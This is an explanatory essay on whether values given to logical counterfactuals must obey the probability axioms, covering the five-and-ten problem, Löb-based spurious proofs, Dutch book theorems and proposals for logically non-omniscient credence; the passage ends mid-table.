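# Must Valuations of Logical Counterfactuals Obey the Probability Axioms?

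## What is a logical counterfactual, and what does it mean to put a number on one?

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be the case if a logically or mathematically false sentence were true, such as "If 7 were even, 14 would be divisible by 4." Decision theorists care about a simpler kind, about what would have happened if a deterministic computer program had chosen a different action. Philosophers and decision theorists have proposed several ways to put numbers on such claims, either as degrees of confidence or as prices for bets. They disagree about whether those numbers must obey the probability axioms.

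### The five-and-ten problem

A program must take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. The program is deterministic, so its code determines which bill it takes, just as arithmetic determines the value of 31 × 47. If the code leads it to take the 5, then "the program takes the 10" is false in the same way as "31 × 47 = 1,400". Taking the 10 is then logically impossible, but explaining why it was the better choice requires reasoning about taking it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses this example to show how badly such reasoning can go.

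The trouble starts with the word "if". Logicians read "if A then B" as "either A is false or B is true". Suppose the program has proved that it will not take the 10. A proof is just a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so the program can go on adding lines:

1. The program does not take the 10. (Already proved.)
2. Either the program does not take the 10, or it gets 0 dollars. (From line 1, since a true sentence stays true when one tacks on an "or".)
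3. If the program takes the 10, it gets 0 dollars. (Line 2 in other words.)

Replace "0 dollars" with "a million dollars" and the proof works just as well. A false sentence implies everything.

This might look harmless, since the program would have to know its choice before making it. But here, slightly simplified, is the program that Demski and Garrabrant consider:

```
universe():
    return agent()        # you get the bill you take

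agent():
    search for a long time for a proof of
        "(agent() = 5 → universe() = x) and (agent() = 10 → universe() = y)"
        where x > y
    if the search succeeds, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

If the search runs long enough, the program takes the 5, although one would expect the search to fail and the program to fall back on the 10. Let P be the sentence "if the program returns 5 the universe returns 5, and if the program returns 10 the universe returns 0". Suppose P has a proof. Then the search succeeds and the program returns 5. The first half of P is then true because the universe also returns 5, and the second half is true because the program does not return 10. So if P is provable, P is true, and the program can prove this implication by the same argument. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then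 P is true" can also prove P. So P has a proof, and the program finds it and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The program takes the 5 because the 10 looks worthless, which is itself a result of the program taking the 5. Thinking for longer does not help. Looking at short proofs first helps only sometimes. It leads a program to the 10 in this tiny universe, but rewriting the universe as more convoluted code that does the same thing makes the shortest proof spurious again.

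Philosophers have a similar problem with ordinary English. They call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, or a counterlogical if the impossibility is logical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives two examples. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would be a famous mathematician" sounds true, and "if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger" sounds false. Standard theories count both as true, because they make a counterfactual true when its conclusion holds in all the relevant possible worlds where the "if" clause holds, and here there are no such worlds. *Vacuists* accept this result and explain away the appearance of falsity. *Nonvacuists* hold that some counterpossibles are false, though they disagree about whether any counterlogicals are.

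Vacuism is awkward for anyone who wants to put numbers on these claims. Suppose the value of "the program would get 0 if it took the 10" is one's confidence that this counterfactual is true. Then a convinced vacuist gives 1 both to it and to "the program would get 10 if it took the 10". These numbers don't help in choosing a bill, so a vacuist who wants to compare the bills needs some other way of valuing what the program would get.

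### Credences, prices and the probability axioms

A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists it as one of three main concepts of probability, alongside evidential support and physical chance. One way to measure a credence is by the price a person considers fair for a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who is 70% confident should, it seems, regard 0.70 as a fair price to buy or sell at. With logical counterfactuals, it is much less clear what the share should pay, because nobody will ever see the program take the 10.

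When an agent supposes that a sentence A is true, $V_A(B)$ is the number the agent gives to a sentence B. The whole assignment $V_A$ is a *valuation*. It can be any assignment of numbers from 0 to 1 to sentences, even one that violates the probability axioms.

To say what good behaviour would be, start with finitely many basic sentences and everything one can build from them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). A truth table has one row for each way of making the basic sentences true or false. A *tautology* is true in every row. Two sentences are *exclusive* if no row makes both of them true. One sentence *entails* another if the second is true in every row where the first is, and two sentences are *propositionally equivalent* if they agree in every row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) then defines a probability function P over sentences by three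 axioms:

- $P(\varphi) \ge 0$ for every sentence φ.
- If φ is a tautology, $P(\varphi) = 1$.
- If φ and ψ are exclusive, $P(\varphi \vee \psi) = P(\varphi) + P(\psi)$.

The last of these is *additivity*, and most of the argument is about it. Three consequences follow quickly.

*The probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1.* Because φ and ¬φ are exclusive, $P(\varphi) + P(\neg\varphi) = P(\varphi \vee \neg\varphi)$, which equals 1 because φ ∨ ¬φ is a tautology.

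*Equivalent sentences get the same value.* If φ and ψ are equivalent, then φ and ¬ψ are exclusive and φ ∨ ¬ψ is a tautology, so $P(\varphi) + P(\neg\psi) = 1$. Since $P(\psi) + P(\neg\psi) = 1$ too, $P(\varphi) = P(\psi)$.

*A sentence is never more probable than anything it entails.* If φ entails ψ, then ψ is equivalent to φ ∨ (ψ ∧ ¬φ), whose two disjuncts are mutually exclusive. So $P(\psi) = P(\varphi) + P(\psi \wedge \neg\varphi)$, which is at least $P(\varphi)$.

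Some contradictions can be proved but don't show up in a truth table. A set of sentences is *consistent* if no proof leads from it to a contradiction. "The program takes the 10" is inconsistent with the axioms of arithmetic if the code leads to the 5. In a truth table, however, it is a single unanalysed sentence, true in half of the rows, and refuting it requires a calculation about the code. A sentence is *propositionally consistent* if it is true in at least one row of its truth table. Most of the interesting impossible suppositions are propositionally consistent, and "it is raining and it is not raining" is a rare exception.

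### Three questions about the numbers

People who ask whether logical counterfactuals have probabilities can mean at least three different things.

**Must credences in unproved or false mathematical sentences be probabilities?** The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Nobody knows whether it is true. If a number theorist has credence 0.9 in the conjecture and 0.2 in its negation, is she making a mistake? She is unsure what is true, but she isn't supposing anything, let alone something she knows to be false.

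*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes that an agent should treat its choice as the output of its decision procedure, argues that reasoning about impossibilities is feasible. Its evidence is that mathematicians reason easily about this same conjecture, even though either the conjecture or its negation is likely a contradiction. This is only partly encouraging, because a number theorist can stop considering the false option once somebody finds a proof, whereas a program that compares its options may have to keep evaluating the 10 after proving that it will not take it.

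How much the axioms would constrain her depends on how one reads "tautology". Demski and Garrabrant use the strong reading, on which every logical truth has probability 1, so an ideal reasoner that knew its own code would already know its own action. On the truth-table reading, she may give the conjecture any value, as long as she gives its negation the rest.

**Must values under a supposition follow from unconditional credences by a formula?** The usual candidate is the ratio formula, which divides the credence in "A and B" by the credence in A. If the program is certain that it won't take the 10, the formula gives 0/0. A little doubt makes the formula well defined, but Demski and Garrabrant give an example where the outcome is no better. An agent almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then it would be insane and would come to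 harm in other ways too. Suppose its credence in going right is 0.001 and its credence in going right and coming to harm is 0.00099. The formula then gives 0.99 for "I come to harm" on the supposition "I go right", so the agent keeps going left, even if the right path is better.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* finds the same problem in agents that use logical induction (a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences before they are proved or refuted) and condition on actions they do not take. An agent could avoid this problem by setting its values under "I go right" directly instead of calculating them from the ratio. Those values might still obey all three axioms, so giving up the ratio formula does not require giving up additivity.

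**For one fixed impossible supposition A, must $V_A$ be additive?** Suppose the program in fact takes the 5, and let A be "the program takes the 10". If $V_A$ assigns 0.3 to "it gets an old 10-dollar bill" and 0.3 to "it gets a new one", must $V_A$ assign 0.6 to "it gets a 10-dollar bill, old or new"?

A valuation that supposes A can satisfy the probability axioms. A is propositionally consistent, so one can spread weights that sum to 1 over the rows of the truth table where A is true. The result satisfies all the axioms and gives A the value 1. But it cannot also give every theorem of arithmetic the value 1. Arithmetic proves ¬A, so A and ¬A would both get 1, and their values would sum to 2. Anyone who wants probabilities under an impossible supposition therefore has to give some provable sentences values below 1.

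Proofs do not give the right weights either. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, an agent gets 5 for action 2. For action 1, it gets 10 if Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) is consistent and 0 if not. It takes action 1 only if it finds, within a length limit, a proof that action 1 yields 10. No proof that short exists, so it takes action 2. Peano arithmetic then has a short proof of "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0" and a much longer proof of "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10". Intuitively, the right answer is 10 because arithmetic is consistent, so the shorter proof is misleading. The post mentions that anyone less sure of that intuition could use a probability distribution with some weight on each payoff. That assumes additivity, but some weaker schemes do not, including Alex Appel's proof-length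 valuations, where a short disproof of a sentence under A forces its value down.

Decision theorists need an answer to this question about $V_A$ in particular. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes the obvious method for choosing, which is to calculate the expected utility of taking each available action and pick the action with the highest. For a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment, all but one of the suppositions that it takes a given action are logical counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that the method needs a satisfactory theory of counterfactual reasoning, and that nobody had one yet.

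"The utility to expect" is normally calculated by multiplying each payoff by its value under the supposition and adding the results. Without additivity, this sum can depend on how one describes the outcomes. Suppose that under A the program assigns 0.4 to getting 10 dollars and 0.6 to getting nothing. Taking the 10 then has an expected payoff of 4 dollars, so the program takes the 5. Now suppose it splits the 10-dollar outcome into getting an old bill and getting a new bill, at 0.3 each as before. The sum becomes 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 6, so it takes the 10, even though only the description has changed. These values are still fairly reasonable, since each sentence and its negation can sum to 1 and no disjunction gets more than the sum of its parts.

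The program could avoid this problem by always using the same description, with one entry per payoff. This works for two payoffs but can fail for three, because a valuation can give 1/2 to each payoff and 1/2 to each pair of payoffs while the values of every sentence and its negation still sum to 1. If the payoffs are $6, $7 and $8, the program's expected payoff is then $10.50, which is more than any of the three. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 would fix this, but the rescaled weights are a probability distribution over the payoffs.

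## Why would prices have to obey the axioms at all?

Suppose a program values taking the 10 at 4 dollars, and then at 6 dollars once it distinguishes old bills from new ones. The philosopher Frank Ramsey described this fault in 1926. He wrote that if someone's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, their choices will depend on how the options are worded, which he thought absurd. He added in passing that a cunning bettor could make a book against them and win whatever happened.

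The Dutch book argument originates partly in that remark and partly in the work of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who found the same idea independently. According to *The subjective theory*, a textbook chapter on Ramsey and de Finetti, de Finetti had a complete version by April 1928 and published first, because Ramsey's paper only came out in 1931, after his death at 26. In *La prévision*, de Finetti (1937) called degrees of belief *coherent* if nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

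### One Dutch book in numbers

Suppose a psychologist wants to measure how strongly a man believes something. She asks him to name a price for a share in it, and only afterwards decides how many shares to trade and whether she is buying or selling. He would name a low price if he knew he was buying and a high one if he knew he was selling. Since he doesn't know which he will do, he does best to name the price he thinks is right. The stakes should be small compared with his wealth, but large enough for him to take the question seriously. De Finetti did something similar with his students, who assigned probabilities to the results of Italian football games.

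Let H1 be "the home team wins" and H2 be "the game is a draw". These are exclusive. A student prices H1 at 0.30, H2 at 0.40, and H1 ∨ H2 ("the home team does not lose") at 0.80. A bookie who knows these prices proposes three trades:

- The student buys a share in H1 ∨ H2 for 0.80.
- The student sells a share in H1 for 0.30.
- The student sells a share in H2 for 0.40.

The student has paid 0.80 and received 0.70, so he is down 0.10 before the game starts. Here is what happens afterwards:

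| Result | Share in H1 ∨ H2 | Share in H1 (sold) | Share in H2 (sold) | Net cost of the trades | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Draw | +1 | 0 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Away win | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The student lost 0.10 whatever the result of the game, because a share in H1 ∨ H2 pays exactly what a share in H1 and a share in H2 pay together, and he bought that payoff for 0.80 and sold it for 0.70. If he had priced the disjunction too low, at 0.60, the bookie would have reversed all three trades and the student would still have lost 0.10. Skyrms's *Coherence* gives a version with contracts on a race, valued in gold. A bookie who values each of two contracts at one ounce has to value the disjunctive contract at two, because it pays exactly what the two pay together.

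The other two axioms are easier to justify. If the student prices a tautology at 0.90, the bookie buys a share from him for 0.90 and always collects 1. If he prices anything below zero, he is offering to pay someone to take a share that can never cost them anything.

When two sentences can be true together, the bookie needs four trades. *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (Negri, 2018) bases its proof on the fact that, in every row of the truth table, shares in φ ∨ ψ and φ ∧ ψ together pay the same as shares in φ and ψ. If the two pairs have different total prices, the bookie sells the agent the more expensive pair and buys the cheaper one.

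### The general theorem

All of these books are instances of one theorem, whose statement does not involve logic. The agent's prices for a list of sentences φ₁, …, φₙ form a vector $p = (p_1, \dots, p_n)$. A *payoff vector* $v = (v_1, \dots, v_n)$ lists what one share in each sentence pays under one way of settling the bets. For H1, H2 and H1 ∨ H2, the payoff vectors are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0).

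Suppose the agent buys $s_i$ shares in each φᵢ, where a negative number means selling. The agent's gain is then

$$s \cdot (v - p) = \sum_i s_i (v_i - p_i).$$

A Dutch book is a choice of $s$ that makes this negative for every payoff vector on the list. The *convex hull* of the payoff vectors is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The theorem is that an agent who buys and sells at prices $p$ is safe from a sure loss exactly when $p$ is in the convex hull of the possible payoff vectors.

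Steeger (2017) proves this result, which he takes from a 2007 paper by Kühr and Mundici, in *Betting on Quantum Objects*. He wants to apply it to particles whose properties may not obey classical logic. Payoffs may be any numbers from 0 to 1. If there are infinitely many payoff vectors, the set of them must contain its limits, and the hull must also include the limits of the weighted averages.

In the football example, averaging the three payoff vectors with weights a, b and c gives (a, b, a + b), so the third number is always the sum of the first two. This means (0.3, 0.4, 0.7) is in the hull, with weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, but the student's (0.3, 0.4, 0.8) is not.

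The proof has two halves, and for a finite list of payoff vectors both are short.

*If p is in the hull, there is no book.* In this case $p = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$ for some weights $\alpha_j$. Whatever the agent trades, the average of the possible gains, using the same weights, is

$$\sum_j \alpha_j \, s \cdot (v_j - p) = s \cdot (p - p) = 0.$$

Numbers that average to zero cannot all be negative. *The subjective theory* uses the same argument when it calculates that the bookie's expected gain at the agent's own prices is zero.

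*If p is outside the hull, there is a book.* Let $c$ be the point of the hull nearest to $p$, and let the agent buy $s = p - c$. Now draw the hyperplane through $c$ at right angles to the line from $c$ to $p$ (in three dimensions this is an ordinary plane). No point of the hull can be on $p$'s side of it. If some $v$ were, then the whole segment from $c$ to $v$ would lie in the hull, and a small step along it would lead to a point nearer to $p$ than $c$ is. So $s \cdot (v - c) \le 0$ for every payoff vector, and therefore

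$$s \cdot (v - p) = s \cdot (v - c) - s \cdot (p - c) \le -|s|^2 < 0.$$

The agent loses at least $|s|^2$ in every case. For the student's prices, this recipe gives $s = (-1/30, -1/30, 1/30)$. He sells H1, sells H2 and buys H1 ∨ H2, as before, but trades only a thirtieth of a share of each.

The probability axioms come from the choice of payoff vectors. Suppose the vectors are the rows of a truth table, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Every row assigns each sentence a nonnegative number, each tautology 1, and each disjunction of mutually exclusive sentences the sum of the numbers it assigns to the disjuncts. Averaging preserves these properties, so every price list in the hull obeys the axioms.

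It also works the other way round. Take any probability function $P$, and for each row $r$ of the truth table let $\rho_r$ be the sentence that describes it, such as "the first basic sentence is true and the second is false". These descriptions are exclusive and one of them always holds, so the numbers $P(\rho_r)$ sum to 1 and can serve as weights. Any sentence φ is equivalent to the disjunction of the descriptions of the rows where it is true. So

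$$P(\varphi) = \sum_r P(\rho_r)\, v_r(\varphi),$$

where $v_r(\varphi)$ is 1 if φ is true in row $r$ and 0 if it is false. This is a weighted average of the rows, so $P$ is in the hull.

An agent whose prices break the axioms is therefore open to a Dutch book, and an agent whose prices obey them is not. The second claim is the converse Dutch book theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits to Kemeny and Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955. The argument depends on this theorem because, if agents with additive prices could suffer the same kind of sure loss, the danger of that loss would be no reason to have additive prices.

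The valuation that gave 1/2 to each of three payoffs and to each pair of them is also outside the hull, although it satisfies the excluded-middle condition. A bookie can sell the agent a share in each of the three payoffs for 1.50 in total, and exactly one share will pay 1. The same book works even if the agent has never priced the pairs.

Both theorems depend on a match between the axioms and the list of payoff vectors. A truth table treats the two halves of "If Socrates is wise, then someone is wise" as unrelated sentences, so the whole is not a tautology in the truth-table sense, and an agent can price it at 0.90 without breaking any of the three axioms. But it is a logical truth, so an agent who sells a share in it for 0.90 is certain to lose 0.10. If that counts as a sure loss, the converse theorem fails here. Requiring every logical truth to have price 1 repairs the theorem, and is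 the same as removing the rows where a logical truth is false. With fewer payoff vectors, the hull is smaller, so fewer price lists are safe.

The converse also covers only some sets of bets. Kemeny and Lehman allowed finitely many, and a person whose prices obey all three axioms can still face a Dutch book made of infinitely many bets or of bets placed at different times.

### What the theorem assumes

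The football example satisfies four assumptions so easily that one can miss them. With logical counterfactuals each of them is open to dispute.

1. *Someone settles every bet.* The student only loses if the bets go ahead and pay out. By the end of the game everybody knows the score, but nobody will ever see what a program would have got from a bill it did not take.
2. *One of the listed truth assignments fixes the payoffs.* The hull theorem works for any list, so a longer list, for instance one that includes impossible worlds, can make more prices safe.
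3. *The agent buys and sells at one price.* Dealers in real markets quote a lower price for buying than for selling, which makes them harder to exploit.
4. *An agent who accepts each of several bets on its own will accept them all together.* The student loses for certain only if he makes all three trades. Any two of them would have left him a chance of a profit.

If the numbers are credences, the argument also needs a reason why someone with credence q in a sentence should regard q as a fair price for a share in it. The usual reason is that a fair bet has an expected gain of zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hedden's observation that this reasoning already presupposes the excluded-middle condition, which is part of what the argument is supposed to establish.

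The number theorist, for example, has credence 0.9 in the twin prime conjecture and 0.2 in its negation. If she buys a share in the conjecture at price q, she gains 1 − q if it is true and loses q if it is false. Her expected gain is 0.9(1 − q) − 0.2q, which is zero when q is 9/11, or about 0.82. The same calculation for the negation gives 2/11, or about 0.18. These two prices sum to 1, so no bookie can make a Dutch book against her with the two shares, even though her credences sum to 1.1.

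She could also start from the share's expected payout, 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, and value it at 0.90. Her two prices would then be 0.90 and 0.20, and a bookie could sell her both shares for 1.10 and pay back 1. So whether the bookie can exploit her depends on which of two reasonable-looking calculations she uses. Ramsey would presumably have counted this dependence as a fault in itself.

### Is it irrational to be open to a Dutch book?

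Most people will never meet a bookie who knows their credences, and anyone who does can decline to bet. Even someone who has to bet may be fairly safe, because choosing bets that guarantee a loss might require the bookie to know a very complicated logical truth. It is also hard to see why a sure loss that nobody expects to suffer should make a belief irrational.

If the student reverses his three trades, he gains 0.10 whatever the result, and he finds the reversed trades just as acceptable because he buys and sells at the same price. Hájek calls the parallel argument, that we ought to violate the axioms because doing so makes sure gains possible, the "Czech Book Argument". He blocks it by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Someone with additive prices can then make sure gains too, for example by buying a share in a tautology for 0.90 if somebody offers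 it at that price. A sure gain then no longer requires breaking the axioms, though accepting this kind of sure loss still does.

A popular reply to the whole complaint is that the money doesn't matter, and the book only reveals an inconsistency in the student's evaluations. He values the same set of payoffs at 0.70 when it is described as two shares and at 0.80 when it is described as one. He does this whether or not any bookies exist, even if he refuses to bet or happens to end up on the winning side. This reading fits Ramsey's remark about the wording of options.

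This seems right for the student, but it does not cover every violation of the axioms. Someone who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved might price it at 0.90. If the axioms require every mathematical truth to have price 1, she violates them. But it is not obvious that she has given two values to one thing, and 0.90 may be a sensible response to her evidence. The reply works best for additivity, where it relies on the fourth assumption.

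*Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* defends the Dutch book argument against most of its critics but doesn't claim that it compels everyone. It traces the objection to assuming that the values of separate bets add up to a 1978 paper by Henry Kyburg and a 1986 paper by Frederic Schick. The student values a share in H1 at 0.30 and a share in H2 at 0.40. He must value the pair at 0.70 only if the values add up, and he may deny that they do. He can say that the pair is worth 0.80 to him, the same as the share in H1 ∨ H2. He then values the same payoffs equally, and he will refuse to sell the pair for 0.70.

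In everyday life, it is sometimes sensible to accept either of two bets but not both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with 4 dollars who needs 2 of them for the bus. He might be happy to pay 2 dollars for either of two bets that could win him enough to buy a newspaper for the ride, but if he took both he might have to walk home.

One can handle the bus passenger's case by keeping the stakes small, as de Finetti did, or by measuring payoffs in utility instead of dollars. The philosopher David Christensen considered "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. These repairs address the fact that the passenger's last 2 dollars are worth more to him than his first 2. They do not answer Schick, because someone who values every dollar equally can still ask why the price of two uncertain prospects together has to be the sum of their separate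 prices.

But this way out makes the student's prices depend on what he already holds. Suppose he buys H1 ∨ H2 for 0.80 and sells H1 for 0.30. He has spent 0.50 on a position that pays 1 if the game is a draw and nothing otherwise. A share in H2 pays the same, and he prices it at 0.40. To avoid such trades, he has to check what he holds before he quotes a price for anything else. Trading like this is not inconsistent, but it means that 0.30 is his price for a share in H1 only when he holds nothing that bears on the game.

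A program that chooses by multiplying payoffs by values and adding the results cannot reject the package assumption, because its method of choosing relies on it. The program values taking the 10 as a bundle of shares, ten in "it gets an old 10-dollar bill" and ten in "it gets a new one", and sets the bundle's value equal to the total of the separate prices.

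## Does the argument bind someone who cannot tell what is logically possible?

The football student can easily see that a home win and a draw exclude each other. Many logical facts are much harder to see, but the probability axioms require credence 1 in every tautology, however long. Their usual extension requires credence 1 in every theorem, including those that nobody has proved yet. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*.

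Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, point out that the sixth decimal digit of π is a constant in an ordinary probability model, equal to 2 in every state. Someone who doesn't know the digit might sensibly price "the sixth digit is 2" at 0.10. A bookie who knows it can then buy a share from her for 0.10 and collect 1. Every payoff vector on the usual list has a 1 for this sentence, so 1 is the only safe price.

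In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" entails it. A sentence is never more probable than anything it entails, so a perfect reasoner must then be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

But the bookie can now win just by knowing a logical fact that the other person doesn't, a point Garrabrant and colleagues credit to the philosopher Ellery Eells. A bookie who had already heard the final score could take money from the football student too, however sensible the student's prices were, and nobody would call the student incoherent for that. The digit of π, unlike the score, could not have been anything else, but this doesn't help someone trying to work out what it is.

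Restricting "tautology" to truth-table tautologies excuses her, but not everyone. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a first-year student who has just learned to draw truth tables and has to check Peirce's Law, ((p → q) → p) → p. Because this is a tautology, the axioms require the student to be certain of it before she starts. Yet it seems rational for her to begin unsure and become more confident as each of the four rows comes out true.

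The statistician Leonard Savage raised the difficulty in 1967 with the example of a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by allowing for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that this would lead to paradox, but could not prove it. One worry is a regress, since deciding whether a calculation is worth doing also takes thought.

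### Which possibilities count?

The philosopher Ian Hacking published a solution in the same year, and Pettigrew develops it. Pettigrew starts from how the Dutch book argument works: it faults someone for accepting bets when refusing them would have left her better off in every possible world. Adding logically impossible worlds to the list leaves fewer betting prices open to this criticism.

For the criticism to be fair, the list of worlds must contain more than the actual world, because otherwise every losing bet would be irrational. Leaving out every world that breaks a necessary truth is also too harsh. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so it is impossible for one to have been a protégé of the activist Ella Baker and the other not. But someone who has never learned that they were the same man can bet as if they were two without reasoning badly. Pettigrew says the same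 about someone who has not yet ruled out there being only finitely many primes.

Hacking's list contains the *personally possible* worlds, those this person has not yet ruled out by observation, deduction or any other kind of thinking. Her prices are at fault only if they lie outside the hull of those worlds. Hacking came to identify these worlds with the ones compatible with what she knows. Pettigrew keeps the two ideas separate so that his account does not depend on a theory of knowledge.

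Pettigrew's main example shows how the axioms come back as a person learns some logic. Someone has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B":

| What the person has worked out | Rows left | Safe prices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | Any numbers from 0 to 1 |
| C is "A or B" | 4 | C is at least as high as A and as B, and no higher than their sum |
| A and B also exclude each other | 3 | C is equal to the sum of A and B |

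The football student priced A at 0.30, B at 0.40 and C at 0.80. These prices are safe at the first stage but not at the second, because 0.80 is more than 0.70, the sum of his prices for A and B. If he had priced C at 0.60, he would have remained safe until he worked out that a game cannot be both a home win and a draw, so subadditivity applies again before additivity does.

Sinan Dogramaci objects that a rule like this is empty, because any proposition might be false as far as some person can tell, and that person could then doubt it without violating the rule. Pettigrew replies that the rule can still bind each person on some propositions, even if there is no proposition on which it binds everybody. For example, he has taught logic many times and has ruled out every world where (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p) is false. He would violate the rule if something went wrong in his head and left him with credence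 0.5 in that proposition.

This reply depends on distinguishing between ruling out a world and pricing as if one had. Suppose the student insists on his 0.80. He may have ruled out the row where C is true but A and B are both false, and then mispriced C, or he may never have ruled it out. If a person's prices were the only evidence of what they had ruled out, nobody could be incoherent. Seidenfeld and colleagues raise a similar worry when they ask what remains of the old distinction between coherent and incoherent prices if each agent may choose the list. Pettigrew does not say in detail when a person counts as having ruled out a world. He tries to say when ignorance deserves criticism, using a theorem about the value of gathering information before a decision, and he still requires logical omniscience of ideal agents with no limits on computation or storage.

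Other proposals fix the list from outside. Daniel Garber, in 1983, kept all the tautologies but treated "H entails E" as one unanalysed sentence. He wanted to explain how a scientist can gain confidence in a hypothesis by learning that it entails something she already knew. The standard case is Einstein's gravitational field equations (H) and a long-known anomaly in the orbit of Mercury (E). Deleting the row where H is true and E is false does nothing here, because the scientist is already certain of E and gives that row no weight. But suppose she also has credences about the entailment:

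| | H entails E | H does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| H true | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| H false | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Her credence in H is 0.5. When she learns that H entails E, only the left-hand column remains, and her credence in H rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. She obeyed all three axioms both before and after learning this logical fact.

Garber's method requires the agent to understand what "H entails E" means. Someone who doesn't may still allow a row where H and "H entails E" are true and E is false. Pettigrew notes that if H, E and "H entails E" are the only sentences she has credences in, none of them is false in that row and true in all the others. She therefore can't delete only that row by learning that one of them is true, and has to rule it out directly.

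Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal also allows more rows. As Seidenfeld and colleagues summarise it, Gaifman restricts the rules of deduction that credences must respect, so logically equivalent sentences need not get the same value. Someone could then value "31 × 47 = 1,457" below "1 + 1 = 2" as long as no permitted deduction connects them.

Seidenfeld and colleagues find Garber's and Gaifman's proposals too strict, because a person's actual limits need not fall where either proposal puts them. The student checking Peirce's Law, for instance, would still fail Garber's test. They also object that neither these proposals nor Hacking's includes a theory of how such an agent should decide what to do.

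### Measuring the incoherence instead of excusing it

Seidenfeld and colleagues would rather keep the strict standard and measure how badly someone falls short of it. Rounding a probability distribution to either 10 or 2 decimal places can make the prices incoherent, but rounding to 2 seems worse. Their *rate of incoherence* is the loss a bookie can guarantee divided by an amount that reflects the size of the bets. In the version they recommend for mathematical ignorance, this amount is the stake. If someone sets a price of p on a quantity that always equals c, the rate is |c − p|. The woman who priced "the sixth digit is 2" at 0.10 has a rate of 0.90.

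They also show how to go on reasoning from incoherent prices. Suppose someone prices bets on three exclusive events, one of which must happen, at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, which sum to 0.9 instead of 1. She then has to price a bet on the third event against the first, refunded if the second happens. A coherent person would use the ratio 0.4/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.57. She can use the same ratio without increasing her rate of incoherence, so she doesn't have to repair all her prices before using ordinary probability reasoning.

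One can then learn about Savage's digit by experiment. If a square is inscribed in a circle, a random point in the circle lands in the square with probability 2/π. One could try to keep the learner coherent by having an assistant throw the points and conceal how the square relates to π, so that she treats the probability as an ordinary unknown. After 10¹⁶ throws, the assistant could use her updated credences to conclude on her behalf, with more than 99.9% confidence, that the sixth digit is 2. But she would first have to say exactly what knowledge of hers the assistant should hide, and it isn't clear how she could. If we instead let her be incoherent and measure her rate of incoherence, nothing has to be hidden. She starts with incoherent credences over the values of 2/π and updates them by Bayes' rule. As the throws accumulate, her credences concentrate on the true value and her rate of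 incoherence tends to zero.

This is a good account of learning but a less convincing measure of irrationality. When c is a mathematical constant, |c − p| is just the size of the mistake. Someone who gives 0.90 to the right digit on a hunch has a rate of 0.10, much better than the woman who gives each digit 0.10 because she has no idea. She also can't calculate her own rate without knowing the digit.

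### Loss under every interpretation

*Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani 2015) keeps the yes-or-no verdict but redefines "whatever happens". Mahtani starts with ordinary belief. Someone who believes that all pencils are fish is deluded but consistent, because the sentence would be true if "pencil" meant cat and "fish" meant mammal. Someone who also believes that some pencil is not a fish is inconsistent, because no change of meaning makes both sentences true.

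Similarly, a person's credences are incoherent only if some set of bets that she accepts as fair loses money under every interpretation of the non-logical words. Mahtani's Alan, for example, has credence 0.6 in "all whales are mammals" and 0.5 in its negation. A bookie who knows his prices and the logical structure of each sentence, but not what "whale" means, can sell him both shares for a total of 1.10 and pay back 1 under any interpretation of the word.

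Mahtani addresses uncertainty about oneself. Charlotte has credence 0.75 that London is a capital city, and credence 0.8 that her credence in this is 0.75. She therefore considers it fair to receive 0.80 in return for paying 1 if her credence about London is 0.75. It is, so she loses 0.20. Anyone who can see her credences knows this in advance, so she fails the usual test, but she passes Mahtani's because "credence" could have meant something else, and then she might have won.

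It is tempting to hope that the test will excuse mathematical ignorance in the same way. It does in some cases:

| Prices | Certain loss under every interpretation? |
|---|---|
| Twin prime conjecture 0.9, its negation 0.2 | Yes: the two shares cost 1.10 and exactly one pays 1 |
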